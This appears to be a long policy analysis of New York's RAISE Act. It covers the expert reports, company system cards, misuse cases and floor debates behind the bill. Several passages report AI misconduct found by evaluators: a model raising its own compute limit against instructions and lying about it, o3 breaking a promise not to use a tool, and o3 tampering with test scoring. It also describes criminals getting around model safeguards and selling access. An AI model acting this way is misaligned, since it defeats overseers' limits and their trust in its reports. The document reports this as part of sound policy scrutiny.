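Bengio's list offers little support for the law's specific provisions. Nothing in it explains why New York set the threshold at 100 deaths or gave developers 72 hours to report an incident. Each provision needs evidence that bears on it directly. For example, experiments showing that models help novices make pathogens would support a duty to test for that ability, and evidence that written safety plans prevent accidents would support a duty to have one.

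There was little evidence of that second kind. AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, which came out a few weeks before Hochul signed the bill, reported that the number of companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled in 2025, but that nobody yet knew how well the frameworks worked in practice. The RAISE Act's central duty was to have a safety plan, so this uncertainty mattered more to the bill than most of the risks on the list.

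### The California report and the closing window

The California report was also a synthesis, but it recommended policies as well. Newsom had asked for it in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They released a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses from academics, businesses, campaign groups and others, and published the final version on 17 June.

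"The California Report on Frontier AI Policy" does not argue for or against any particular bill. California's SB 53 nonetheless "seeks to implement the report's recommendations", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The Office of the Governor of California (2025) had offered the report as a framework for policymakers across the country, so the RAISE Act's sponsors were using it as Newsom's office intended.

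The final report appeared five days after the New York vote, so it could help persuade Hochul to sign the bill but couldn't have helped to pass it. The sentence the sponsors quoted was already in the March draft, and Transformer's *California's surprisingly good AI policy report* quoted it from there. The sponsors could therefore have used it before the vote, but they didn't include it in their 12 June release.

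In the full sentence, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that if people are to learn the right lessons from the history of the internet, "the opportunity to establish effective AI governance frameworks may not remain open indefinitely". They added that if those who expect the most extreme risks are right, the cost of doing nothing now is "extremely high", but "we are uncertain if they will be". The draft had described these people as those who "speculate" about extreme risks. The final version refers more respectfully to their "analysis", though it does not endorse their conclusion.

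The sponsors introduced this quotation by claiming a "growing consensus among experts" that the window for dealing with severe risks "may close soon". An opportunity that may not last forever could still last for many years, so the quotation doesn't support "soon". It is also weak evidence of a consensus, because the only other report the releases cite, Bengio's, isn't about policy windows, and the two reports aren't independent. Bommasani and Deborah Raji helped write both, Percy Liang and Dawn Song were senior advisers on both, and Bengio reviewed the California draft.

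Bommasani and colleagues took their account of AI's risks directly from Bengio but got the timing wrong. They wrote that some experts believe societal-scale harm could come within "the next few months", where Bengio had written years.

### The case for acting under uncertainty

The argument that governments have limited time to act rests on a comparison with the internet. Its designers built the early network for a small group of users who trusted one another, and paid little attention to security. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines online. It copied itself uncontrollably and compromised 5–10% of those machines within a day. The courts convicted Morris, but the network's weaknesses remained, and they became much harder to fix as businesses and the public came to depend on it. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that early choices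 tend to become hard to reverse, so governments should assess risks before that happens.

They acknowledged that AI differs from the internet, since developers can test a model in isolation and have more control over its release. The comparison also fits the RAISE Act only loosely, because the internet's problem lay in its technical design, while the bill mostly required companies to write plans and report incidents. A legislature could add those duties later, though by then companies might have more money and more reason to resist.

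Bommasani and colleagues also argued that governments need not wait for harm to happen before they act. They wrote that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict the damage, and that governments can also learn from simulations, tests and the history of other industries. They cited the Stern Review, a 2006 British study of climate change. The review estimated that inaction could eventually cost 5% of world output a year, and perhaps as much as 20%, while cutting emissions would cost about 1%.

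By this reasoning, a safety rule is worth having if p × r × L > C, where p is the probability of a disaster without the rule, r is the share of that probability the rule would remove, L is the loss from the disaster, and C is the cost of the rule. The Stern Review could estimate the costs and losses. For AI, the two expert reports give reasons to think L could be enormous, but they record wide disagreement about p and do not estimate r for a law like the RAISE Act.

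Bengio described the same difficulty as an "evidence dilemma". Early rules may prove useless or unnecessary, but a government that waits for strong evidence may be unprepared. In the 2026 edition, he and his colleagues added that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work. In their releases, the sponsors mention only the danger of waiting.

The Californian answer was to begin with cheap rules that produce better evidence. Bommasani and colleagues called the evidence on hacking, biological attacks and loss of control "inconclusive", and gave that as a reason to make companies disclose more. They thought disclosure would cost little because companies already produce much of the information. This is a good argument for a modest law, but a weaker one for the June bill's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, which could cost a developer far more than disclosure.

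### What the California report recommended

On transparency, Bommasani and colleagues wanted companies to publish more about five subjects:

- where they get their training data
- how they manage safety risks
- how they protect their models from theft
- how they test models before release
- how people use the models afterwards

They relied on a 2024 index that scored major developers on openness. Developers averaged 31% for openness about measures to reduce risk and 15% for openness about the effects of models in use. The June bill covered safety, security and testing, but not the other two subjects.

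They recommended a government-run incident-reporting system, compulsory for developers and voluntary for users. They advised defining incidents narrowly at first, so that trivial reports wouldn't bury the important ones, and widening the definition as officials learned more. They also warned that incidents go underreported even in compulsory systems, and that reports are of little use unless an agency has the staff to read them. The June bill defined incidents narrowly and required developers to report them.

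They were more critical of thresholds like the one in the bill. They accepted training compute as an easy first filter but advised against using it alone, because it is a poor guide to how people will use a model and because developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing. The bill's second test, the dollar cost of that computing, has much the same weakness. The bill's clause on distilled models did address one of their concerns.

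The report and the bill differed most on how to check what companies say about themselves. Bommasani and colleagues summed up their approach as "trust but verify", and named outside evaluation and whistleblower protection among the key means of verifying. The sponsors had deleted both from the bill eight days before the report came out. The report cites the earlier print A, so it describes the RAISE Act as a bill that would require annual third-party audits.

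The report suggested that lawmakers consider protecting employees who report dangers that break no law, as Bores had argued in the spring. On outside evaluation, it called for more than the sponsors had ever proposed. Companies' terms of service often forbid independent safety research, so the report called for legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith. It also described the value of evaluators with no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. The auditor in the March bill, whom the developer would have chosen and paid, wouldn't have met that standard.

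## What did the sponsors take from AI companies' own documents?

When the bill passed the Senate, Gounardes issued a release that relied on AI companies' documents as well as the International AI Safety Report. He wrote that people had used American AI models for "citizen surveillance in China", for scams originating in Cambodia, and as part of a "global cybercrime network". He also wrote that OpenAI's latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices.

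Only the biological claim concerns a disaster of the size the bill addressed. Gounardes quoted OpenAI accurately but left out its judgment that the risk from experts was limited. He also left out its prediction that models would soon be able to help novices, which would have strengthened his case. The other three claims describe ordinary crime and political spying on people outside China.

### OpenAI's biology tests

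The biological claim comes from OpenAI's April 2025 system card for its o3 and o4-mini models (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI gave the models four sets of questions.

| Test | What the models had to do | Human scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological threats | Write long answers about five stages of creating a threat | None given | Versions without safety training scored above 20% at every stage |
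| Virology | Answer 350 unpublished multiple-choice questions about experiments that had gone wrong | Average 40% | Both models beat the average, but so did older ones such as GPT-4o |
| Laboratory procedures | Explain in their own words how to fix errors in published procedures (108 questions) | 19 scientists with PhDs: median 42%, consensus 54% | No version reached the consensus score, and only one version of o3 beat the median |
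| Unwritten know-how | Answer multiple-choice questions that are obscure to anyone without hands-on experience | PhD experts: 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% | Both models beat 63%, but neither beat 80% |

The models did well at choosing an answer from a list and worse when they had to work out the problem themselves. Two of the tests were also becoming less useful. Even GPT-4o could pass the virology test, and OpenAI described the long-answer test as close to saturation, which is when a test no longer separates stronger models from weaker ones.

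For the long-answer test, OpenAI used internal versions of the models that it had trained to answer dangerous requests. The versions it planned to release refused every question about operational planning. When Gounardes wrote that the model "can help", he was describing an ability that OpenAI had tried to block in its product. The ability still matters because such blocks sometimes fail. Against a standard set of known tricks for getting around them, o3 avoided unsafe answers 97% of the time and o4-mini 96%. A thief who stole a model's weights could also retrain it to stop refusing, which is one reason the bill required companies to protect the weights.

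### What OpenAI concluded about experts and novices

OpenAI found that the models could help experts with planning, but considered this risk limited because these experts already know a great deal. It thought the ability might be an early sign of what later models could do.

OpenAI was more worried about novices. There are far more of them, and lack of knowledge is one of the things that stops them. OpenAI wrote that several of its tests showed its models "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known threats. It was repeating a warning from the system card for an earlier product, deep research, so the finding wasn't specific to o3. A model that could give novices this help would cross OpenAI's High threshold, but the company's internal safety advisory group decided that neither o3 nor o4-mini had crossed it.

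Gounardes mentioned neither that decision nor the limited risk from experts, and he dropped the word "meaningfully". A legislator who read only his release would probably have thought the danger more immediate than OpenAI did. But OpenAI also wrote that it expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future". That prediction would have helped Gounardes's case, and it soon proved right by OpenAI's own standard. On 22 July, less than six weeks after the vote, Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) reported that the company was treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology because it could potentially give a novice meaningful help in causing severe harm.

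In all these statements OpenAI was concerned with threats that experts already understand. Six days after the vote, Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that the world had not yet reached the point of "completely unknown creation of biothreats", and that the company worried more about people copying known ones.

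### From "can help" to a measured effect

OpenAI's four tests measured how often a model gave a correct answer, and none of them had a person use a model to do anything. The danger depends on what researchers call *uplift*, which is how much more likely people are to succeed with a model than without one. One measure of uplift is p₁ / p₀, where p₁ is a novice's chance of success with the model and p₀ is the chance with only the ordinary internet. A value of 1 means the model makes no difference.

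A model could answer every test question correctly and still have an uplift of 1, because the novice might not know what to ask, might fail to notice a wrong answer, or might lack the manual skill to follow a right one. Tests can also understate a model's abilities. OpenAI called its scores a lower bound, since better prompting or further training might bring out abilities that its tests had missed. OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it was investing in laboratory studies of novices doing harmless substitute tasks, while already putting safeguards in place.

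*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) came much closer to measuring uplift. The experiment began on 26 June 2025, two weeks after the vote, and used models including o3 and o4-mini. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests.

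Participants spent eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The uplift was slightly below 1, but the numbers are too small for the difference to mean anything.

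The AI group did better on some other measures. In growing cells, the easiest of the central tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The difference was just short of statistical significance. People with AI also got further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated an uplift of about 1.4 for a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They built that model after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimate is weaker evidence than the comparison they had originally planned.

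The models may still have helped. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the central tasks. So few people in either group did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result does make a very large effect unlikely for novices like these. It also shows how poorly test scores predict what people can do. The models often produced wrong genetic sequences, which novices couldn't correct, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

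Unlike a determined attacker, the participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which made their work easier. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. One of the two funders that Hong and colleagues name, the Frontier Model Forum, is an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic. The funders had representatives on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

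Gounardes couldn't have known this in June 2025, because Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, between Hochul's two signatures. Their results fit OpenAI's cautious account, which said o3 and o4-mini had not yet reached the High threshold, better than they fit the version in the release.

### The biological evidence at the end of 2026

The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and companies treat their successors as more dangerous. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known weapons and a higher one for new weapons. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. OpenAI had described this risk as "on the cusp" in spring 2025, and two leading companies have since planned for it as a present one.

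A company can treat a model as having crossed a threshold, and apply the required safeguards, because it can't rule out the danger. This is a sensible precaution, but the company may not have measured how much the model helps anyone. Hong and colleagues' estimate, meanwhile, may be far too low for the models of late 2026.

Anthropic doesn't think its models have reached the higher threshold. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it concluded that the model couldn't replace the rare expertise a well-resourced team would need to design and use a new weapon. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the public evidence, objected that this assessment depended heavily on labor-intensive tests. The newest automated test it could find for this threshold dated from May, several models earlier. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz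 agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

### How the sponsors' biological claims grew

On 31 July 2025, after the vote, the sponsors, Gounardes and Bores, issued a release headed "Sam Altman is Right". They wrote that Altman, the head of OpenAI, had warned that AI's ability to create biological threats was becoming "quite significant", and that the world wasn't taking his company seriously. They concluded that "the time to regulate AI to prevent catastrophe is now".

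Altman had spoken at a conference on bank regulation nine days earlier. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025), an audience member asked what kept him up at night. He first described a hostile group obtaining superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, before anyone else can defend against it. He said such a group might design a bioweapon, bring down the power grid or empty the financial system. He then said that models' "bio capability" and "cybersecurity capability" were "getting quite significant", and that OpenAI kept warning about this.

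The sponsors' quotations are again accurate, and Altman was plainly worried about biology. But he also mentioned hacking, and he was explaining a scenario about systems that didn't exist yet. The sponsors drew the conclusion about regulation themselves. Altman didn't mention a bill or ask for a law in his answer. "I don't know what else we can do there," he said. His remark is evidence that the head of a leading company saw a serious danger, but not that he agreed with the sponsors about the remedy.

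In the same conversation, Altman gave a more immediate warning about fraud. He said AI had already defeated voiceprints and most other ways of proving identity apart from passwords, and he expected a "significant impending fraud crisis". The sponsors didn't use this warning, which would have suited a different bill better, since most fraud falls outside the RAISE Act.

By November Bores was writing about biology with fewer qualifications. *RAISE Act will protect New Yorkers from unchecked AI* (Bores and Spence, 2025), which he wrote with Wayne Spence, president of the New York union the Public Employees Federation, said that the top AI companies had already released models that "can assist in the development of biohazards and viruses". OpenAI had raised its own rating by then, so a stronger claim than June's was reasonable. But the article dropped the distinction between experts and novices,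 and any mention of the safeguards that companies put on the models they release. "Can assist" could mean anything from explaining a textbook to guiding a beginner through every step.

### The misuse reports

For the surveillance claim, Gounardes linked a New York Times article from 21 February 2025. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), which he linked for the Cambodian scams, describes the operation. OpenAI had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts whose operators probably worked in China. The operators were writing sales pitches for a tool that would search sites such as X, Facebook and Reddit for calls to protest about human rights in China. They claimed to have passed its findings to Chinese embassies, and to intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom. The people under surveillance were in the West, so the phrase "citizen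 surveillance in China" gets the location wrong.

The phrase "American AI models" is more accurate. The operators used ChatGPT to write the pitches and correct the tool's code, but OpenAI saw no evidence that the tool ran on its models. The model named most often in the code was a small version of Llama 3.1, which Meta, another American company, lets anyone download. OpenAI couldn't tell whether anyone had used the tool.

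The bill would almost certainly not have covered that Llama model, which has 8 billion weights. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight for each fragment of text, so reaching 10²⁶ operations would require about two quadrillion fragments (10²⁶ / (6 × 8 × 10⁹)), far more text than any developer uses.

The claim about Cambodia is accurate. Scammers there appear to have used ChatGPT mainly as a translator. They posed as young women and approached men over 40 by commenting on their posts, which were often about golf. They then moved the conversation to private messages and urged the men to invest in a fake trading scheme. Some conversations mentioned payments of thousands of dollars. OpenAI couldn't see whether the victims paid, though it thought some had lost money.

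Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* describes a group that collected customers' exposed login details, used them to enter AI services, got around the safeguards and sold access to others. Buyers often used this access to make sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft sued and named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

None of this comes close to critical harm as the bill defined it. If every victim of the romance scam lost $10,000, the scammers would need 100,000 victims to reach the bill's $1 billion threshold. Even then the case wouldn't qualify, because people directed the scheme throughout and used the model as a tool. OpenAI's later reports describe much the same kind of crime. Its February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), says abusers typically combine AI with traditional tools such as websites and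 social media accounts. Its July report, *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), describes another Cambodian operation, which involved fake investments, romance, gambling and people posing as police.

The Microsoft case is the most relevant to the bill, though Gounardes didn't explain why. It shows that criminals can remove a model's safeguards and sell the result to strangers. The customers wanted pornography, but someone who wanted help with a pathogen could use the same market. The June bill's reporting duty could have covered a break-in that helped such a buyer.

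The system card Gounardes had already linked contained better evidence about models acting on their own. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, gave a model a computing task with a limit of 100 credits and told it not to change the limit. The model raised the limit to 500 and lied when an administrator asked about it. In another test, o3 promised not to use a certain tool and then used it. Apollo thought these models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe this way, but this behavior is much closer than a translated love letter to the autonomous crime the bill addresses.

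The card also contained evidence that large-scale autonomous crime was still some way off. OpenAI asked o3 and o4-mini to break into a simulated online shop and steal its data. Both failed, even with hints, and succeeded only when OpenAI gave them part of the solution in code.

### How far to trust a company's account of itself

OpenAI's admission about biological threats is better evidence than the same claim from a campaign group, because a company that warns about its own product invites regulation and may frighten customers. It therefore has a reason to stay silent unless the warning is true. Courts use similar reasoning when they give special weight to statements people make against their own interests.

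The reasoning works less well for AI than for cigarettes. A tobacco company gains nothing by calling its product deadly, but an AI company that calls its model dangerously capable is also promoting the model's abilities. Companies can also use reports of misuse as advertising. In its February 2025 report, OpenAI credited its AI-powered tools with catching the abusers and presented its innovations as a defense of "democratic AI" against authoritarian governments.

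A company's reassurances deserve more suspicion than its warnings. OpenAI adapted or helped to write three of the four biology tests, and it set the High threshold under a framework it had just revised. Because its own advisory group placed the models below that threshold, the framework didn't require a separate report on safeguards. OpenAI gave government institutes in the United States and the United Kingdom early access to test the models for biological and other risks, but it didn't include their findings in the card. The admission Gounardes quoted is therefore more credible than the reassurance he omitted. This partly justifies his selection, although readers needed both to judge the risk.

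Honest companies can also get wrong results, because models sometimes cheat on tests. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI for dangerous abilities, had 15 days to test early versions of o3 and o4-mini, and found that o3 tried to cheat in roughly 1% of all attempts. In one task, which was to make a program run faster, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. METR saw no sign that o3 was deliberately hiding its abilities, but warned that its tests might have missed this.

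Anthropic's more recent risk reports give a better idea of what outsiders can add. In its May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion that one kind of catastrophic risk was very low, and expected Anthropic to change the public version in response. In August Anthropic published a second report, which was 186 pages long. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the technical blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier meant to guard against known chemical and biological weapons, and revised its earlier rating of that risk. The disclosure counts in favor of Anthropic's candor, but it also means that the company failed to notice the mistake for most of a year, during which anyone who relied on its account of this safeguard was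 misinformed.

In October, METR reviewed the August report's section on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do great harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic also showed METR examples that it withheld from the public, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

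## What objections did opponents raise, and how did the sponsors answer them on the floor?

The Senate passed the RAISE Act by 58 votes to 1 without asking Gounardes any questions. In the Assembly, Bores answered questions for about ninety minutes, and the bill then passed by a reported 119 to 22. Opponents had set out much of their case in letters over the previous month. They argued that users, not models, cause harm, that nobody could tell what "unreasonable risk" meant, that companies would stop releasing open models, that regulation should be left to Congress, and that the danger was speculative. The bill's text supports much of what the sponsors said about which companies it covered and what those companies would be responsible for. It gives less support to their answers on vague standards and open models.

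### The votes

The official record, the New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2025), covers the bill in about three pages. The clerk read the title and the last section and called the roll, and Gounardes then explained his vote. Jeremy Cooney, a Democrat from Rochester, cast the only no vote and gave no reason.

The record doesn't list the yes votes by party, but they probably came from 37 Democrats and 21 Republicans. This estimate is based on a party-line vote the same day on new judicial districts, in which 59 senators voted and all 21 Republicans among them voted no. Fifty-nine senators also voted on the RAISE Act.

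The Senate's 58 to 1 vote is weak evidence that senators had weighed the arguments for the bill. The three bills just before it, about property tax exemptions in Nassau County, passed by the same margin. Any senator can have a bill laid aside for debate, as the Republican Andrew Lanza did that afternoon with another of Gounardes's bills, but nobody did so with this one. The vote is good evidence that Senate Republicans didn't think the bill worth contesting.

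The Assembly vote was less one-sided. Democrats held just over 100 of the 150 seats, so if the reported count is right, more than a dozen Republicans must have voted yes. Bores called the RAISE Act "this bipartisan bill", which seems fair, in a post that night reproduced in O'Donnell Solutions' *Monday Morning Memo* (2025).

### What Gounardes told the Senate

Gounardes spoke for a few minutes and relied on the warnings of leading computer scientists, and of the heads of companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, that it could do great harm. He didn't mention the International AI Safety Report, OpenAI's system card or the misuse cases that filled his press release of the same day.

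Gounardes identified only one source, a New York Times article by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He paraphrased it as saying that the company wanted government to require a safety plan, guardrails and a "pull-the-plug contingency plan", and added that "that's what we're doing with the RAISE Act today". In the article, Amodei opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws then before Congress and called for a national rule requiring companies to publish their safety policies. The RAISE Act did not require companies to be able to shut down their models. Bores had dropped California's version of that requirement before he introduced the bill.

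Gounardes also told senators that AI "right now is fully capable" of helping to create chemical and biological weapons. That went well beyond OpenAI's statement that its models were on the cusp of giving novices meaningful help. He said the bill would be the first law in the country to require safety plans, but California enacted one first, in September. He described only the safety plan and didn't mention that the bill also banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, which was the duty most likely to cost a company money.

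### Letters about a changing bill

Eight organizations and one individual signed a letter to legislative leaders in May, published as R Street's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. R Street is a free-market think tank, and the other signatories included NetChoice, TechFreedom and the Chamber of Progress. The Consumer Technology Association issued its *Memorandum in Opposition* (2025) on behalf of more than 1,200 companies on 9 June. The AI Alliance (2025), a group that IBM and Meta launched in 2023 to promote open models, sent a letter the next day. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published his concerns after the vote, according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*.

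The sponsors were still rewriting the bill during these weeks, so some of the complaints were out of date by 12 June.

| Critic | Date | Latest text at the time | Complaints that no longer applied on 12 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| R Street and co-signatories | May | March text | Yearly outside audits, fines based on spending on compute |
| Consumer Technology Association | 9 June | Print A | Yearly outside audits |
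| AI Alliance | 10 June | Print B | None |
| Jack Clark | After the vote | Print B | None |

MultiState reported concerns about the audits without saying who had raised them. The Consumer Technology Association was one critic, objecting that there weren't yet enough qualified auditors or agreed standards for them to apply. Its memorandum has the same date as the version of the bill that removed the audits, so it probably came too late to cause the change. The May letter also attacked the audits and could have contributed to their removal.

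Supporters and reporters also described provisions that were no longer in the bill. Four days after the vote, WRVO's *NY lawmakers want to avoid 'critical harm' by AI* (2025) still described a third-party review of safety plans, and O'Donnell Solutions listed protections for whistleblowers.

One complaint in the coalition's letter was that developers might need official approval before introducing or updating a model, but no version of the bill set up an approval system. *RTFB The RAISE Act*, a close reading of the version that passed, called it "centrally a transparency bill". That description is more accurate, although the bill's ban on risky releases goes beyond transparency.

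### Harm by users

The coalition argued that developers can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model, so the state should pursue people who misuse AI rather than regulate the models. The signatories compared regulating models to "holding a car manufacturer responsible for every accident on the road". Julie Samuels, head of Tech:NYC, a trade group that includes Google and Meta, similarly told WRVO that she wanted rules for particular uses of AI, such as in health care decisions.

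This is persuasive for ordinary misuse. The Cambodian scammers in OpenAI's report used ChatGPT mostly to translate. Fraud law applies to them directly, and no sensible rule about models would stop them from translating.

In his statement on the day of the vote, Gounardes made his own car comparison, asking parents whether they would let a child ride in a car with no seatbelt or airbags. The two comparisons are compatible. Car makers don't pay for every crash, but the law makes them fit seatbelts because some drivers will crash whatever the penalties for bad driving.

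In the Assembly, Jake Blumencranz, a Long Island Republican, attacked the bill's threshold for critical harm. He objected that it would exclude a case where a model brought down a plane with 87 passengers but include a crash that killed 110. Bores replied that the courts could already deal with liability after a disaster, and that the bill was about what developers had to plan and test for beforehand. He said it covered only extreme cases and that "we had to draw the line somewhere."

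His answer is better than it may have sounded. A developer deciding whether to release a model can't know how many people will be on a particular plane. If the model could crash a plane carrying 87 passengers, it could probably crash one carrying more, and the developer would have to plan for that. The exact number would matter much more in a law that compensated victims.

Bores could have added that someone who spreads a pathogen may be dead or penniless before any court can act, so the threat of punishment is least effective against the largest harms. This is the main reason to put duties on the developer as well as the user.

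The text mostly supports him on liability. The attorney general could seek penalties if a company broke its duties under the act, but the act gave victims no new right to sue. Print B also limited a developer's responsibility for other people's acts to harm that was foreseeable and preventable. However, print A, published by the New York State Senate, required developers' tests to assess whether a model could be misused, modified or combined with other software in ways that raised the risk of critical harm.

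Another Republican, Brian Maher, asked whether someone who used an Excel spreadsheet to sort companies by name could face penalties, since the order might disadvantage an ethnic group. Bores said no, because the bill created no private right to sue, a sorting function isn't artificial intelligence, Excel is far from being a frontier model, and the bill had no clauses on bias. All four points are correct. The question suggests that some members thought the bill regulated algorithms in general.

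### "Unreasonable risk"

The vagueness complaint is stronger. A company with a finished model had to decide whether releasing it would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but the bill set no probability threshold and listed no tests to pass. If the attorney general later disagreed and a court took her side, a first violation could cost $10 million. The AI Alliance wrote that the bill demanded paperwork "without clear standards for satisfactory procedures and mitigations". Transformer quoted Clark as calling the bill "unclear in some of its key definitions".

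Lawyers would recognize the standard from the general duty to take reasonable care, which courts have applied for generations to drivers, doctors and manufacturers. Under a well-known test from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand, failing to take a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss.

For frontier AI, the probability of harm, P, is hard to estimate. If the potential loss is $1 billion, a developer that puts the probability at 1 in 10,000 would need to spend only $100,000 to prevent it, while an attorney general who puts it at 1 in 100 would expect the developer to spend $10 million. Experts disagree by at least that much about some of the risks the bill addressed, and there were no earlier cases to guide a court, so a company could act in good faith and still guess wrong.

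Opponents also objected to the bill's numerical thresholds. The AI Alliance called the threshold of 10^26 operations an "arbitrary figure" and a bad proxy for risk, because smaller models were catching up with larger ones. If so, that is a reason to cover more models, not fewer. Blumencranz made the same objection to the figure of 100 deaths and summed up Bores's reply as "not arbitrary, but it's a little arbitrary". Bores answered that setting any number requires a choice.

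Legislators can't write a rule that avoids complaints about both arbitrariness and vagueness. A numerical threshold is clear but will put some cases on the wrong side of the line. A word like "unreasonable" avoids that problem because it can fit every case, but nobody can be sure in advance how it will apply. The sponsors used numbers to define which companies were covered and how much harm counted, and they used "unreasonable" to define how much risk was too much.

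The sponsors could have softened the effect by protecting companies that follow a recognized standard, or by giving companies time to correct a fault before they face a penalty. Print A did neither. These critics were hard to satisfy, though. On 9 June the sponsors added tests of foreseeability and prevention to the clause on other people's misuse, and the next day the AI Alliance objected to "untested concepts such as whether developers could reasonably foresee and prevent" harm. Foreseeability is among the oldest ideas in negligence law, and only its application to AI was untested.

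The definition of a safety incident raised similar doubts. The Consumer Technology Association thought it would make developers track "theoretical incidents". This overlooks the bill's requirement of demonstrable evidence, but that evidence only had to show an increased risk of critical harm, and the bill didn't say how large an increase. If a hobbyist found a new way around a model's safeguards, a cautious company might well report it within 72 hours, and officials could receive many trivial reports.

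### Open models and smaller companies

Once the developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights, it can't watch how people use the model, block an abuser or take the model back. The AI Alliance argued that a duty to guard against misuse is therefore "infeasible in an open source context", and that the bill would amount to a "de facto ban" on large open models in New York. The Alliance and the Consumer Technology Association both predicted that startups that build on free models would have to pay for closed ones or make do with older ones.

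The bill clearly covered open releases, because "deploy" included making a model available to others for modification or copying. But in print A, the duty to describe cybersecurity protections applied only to models "within the large developer's control", which presumably excluded copies on other people's computers.

Few open models were large enough to qualify. The biggest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, a leading open model of 2024, has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion fragments of text. At six operations per weight per fragment, the training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well under half the threshold. Later models would cross it, so the complaint applied more to future open models than to the ones New York startups were using.

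For those later models, much would depend on how a court read the bill. Under print B, a developer was responsible for someone else's attack only if a different design or better security, among other things, could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. An attorney general might argue that keeping the weights private was such a measure. If a court agreed, publishing the weights of a dangerous model would be very risky. If the court held that openness was a legitimate choice, the developer would mainly have to show that it had tested what people could do with the model after removing its safeguards.

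"De facto ban" is therefore roughly right for a model that becomes unsafe when strangers retrain it, but overstates the effect on one that stays safe. The sponsors could fairly say that nobody should publish a model that becomes unsafe this way, but they would then have to accept that the bill was harder on open developers than on closed ones, which can keep a dangerous ability behind filters.

The sponsors had a stronger answer on startups. The coalition pointed to New York's more than 2,000 AI startups, but the bill applied only to companies that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models. A company could also be covered if it bought the full intellectual property rights to such a model, according to *AISN 57 The RAISE Act*, a newsletter on AI safety. Few startups could do either. Losing access to open models could still hurt them, but whether they would lose it depends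 on the argument about open releases.

Clark's warning that the bill "represents a real risk to smaller companies" makes more sense if he meant the smaller of the companies it covered. A $10 million penalty is 10% of computing costs for a developer that has spent $100 million on computing, but 1% for one that has spent $1 billion. The percentage-based penalties in the March text would have avoided this imbalance, but the coalition had attacked them for penalizing "the very resources that drive AI research and development".

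### Whether to leave it to Congress

AI companies sell the same model in every state, so if each state writes its own rules, a developer may have to follow fifty sets of them or the strictest everywhere. The coalition warned that the bill would make New York "a de facto national regulator". Two Republicans, Mary Beth Walsh and Daniel Norber, questioned Bores about this on the floor. Walsh asked whether a federal solution would be better, and he agreed that it would. Norber asked whether existing federal agencies could do the job, which Bores called a "great question for whichever party is currently controlling these agencies".

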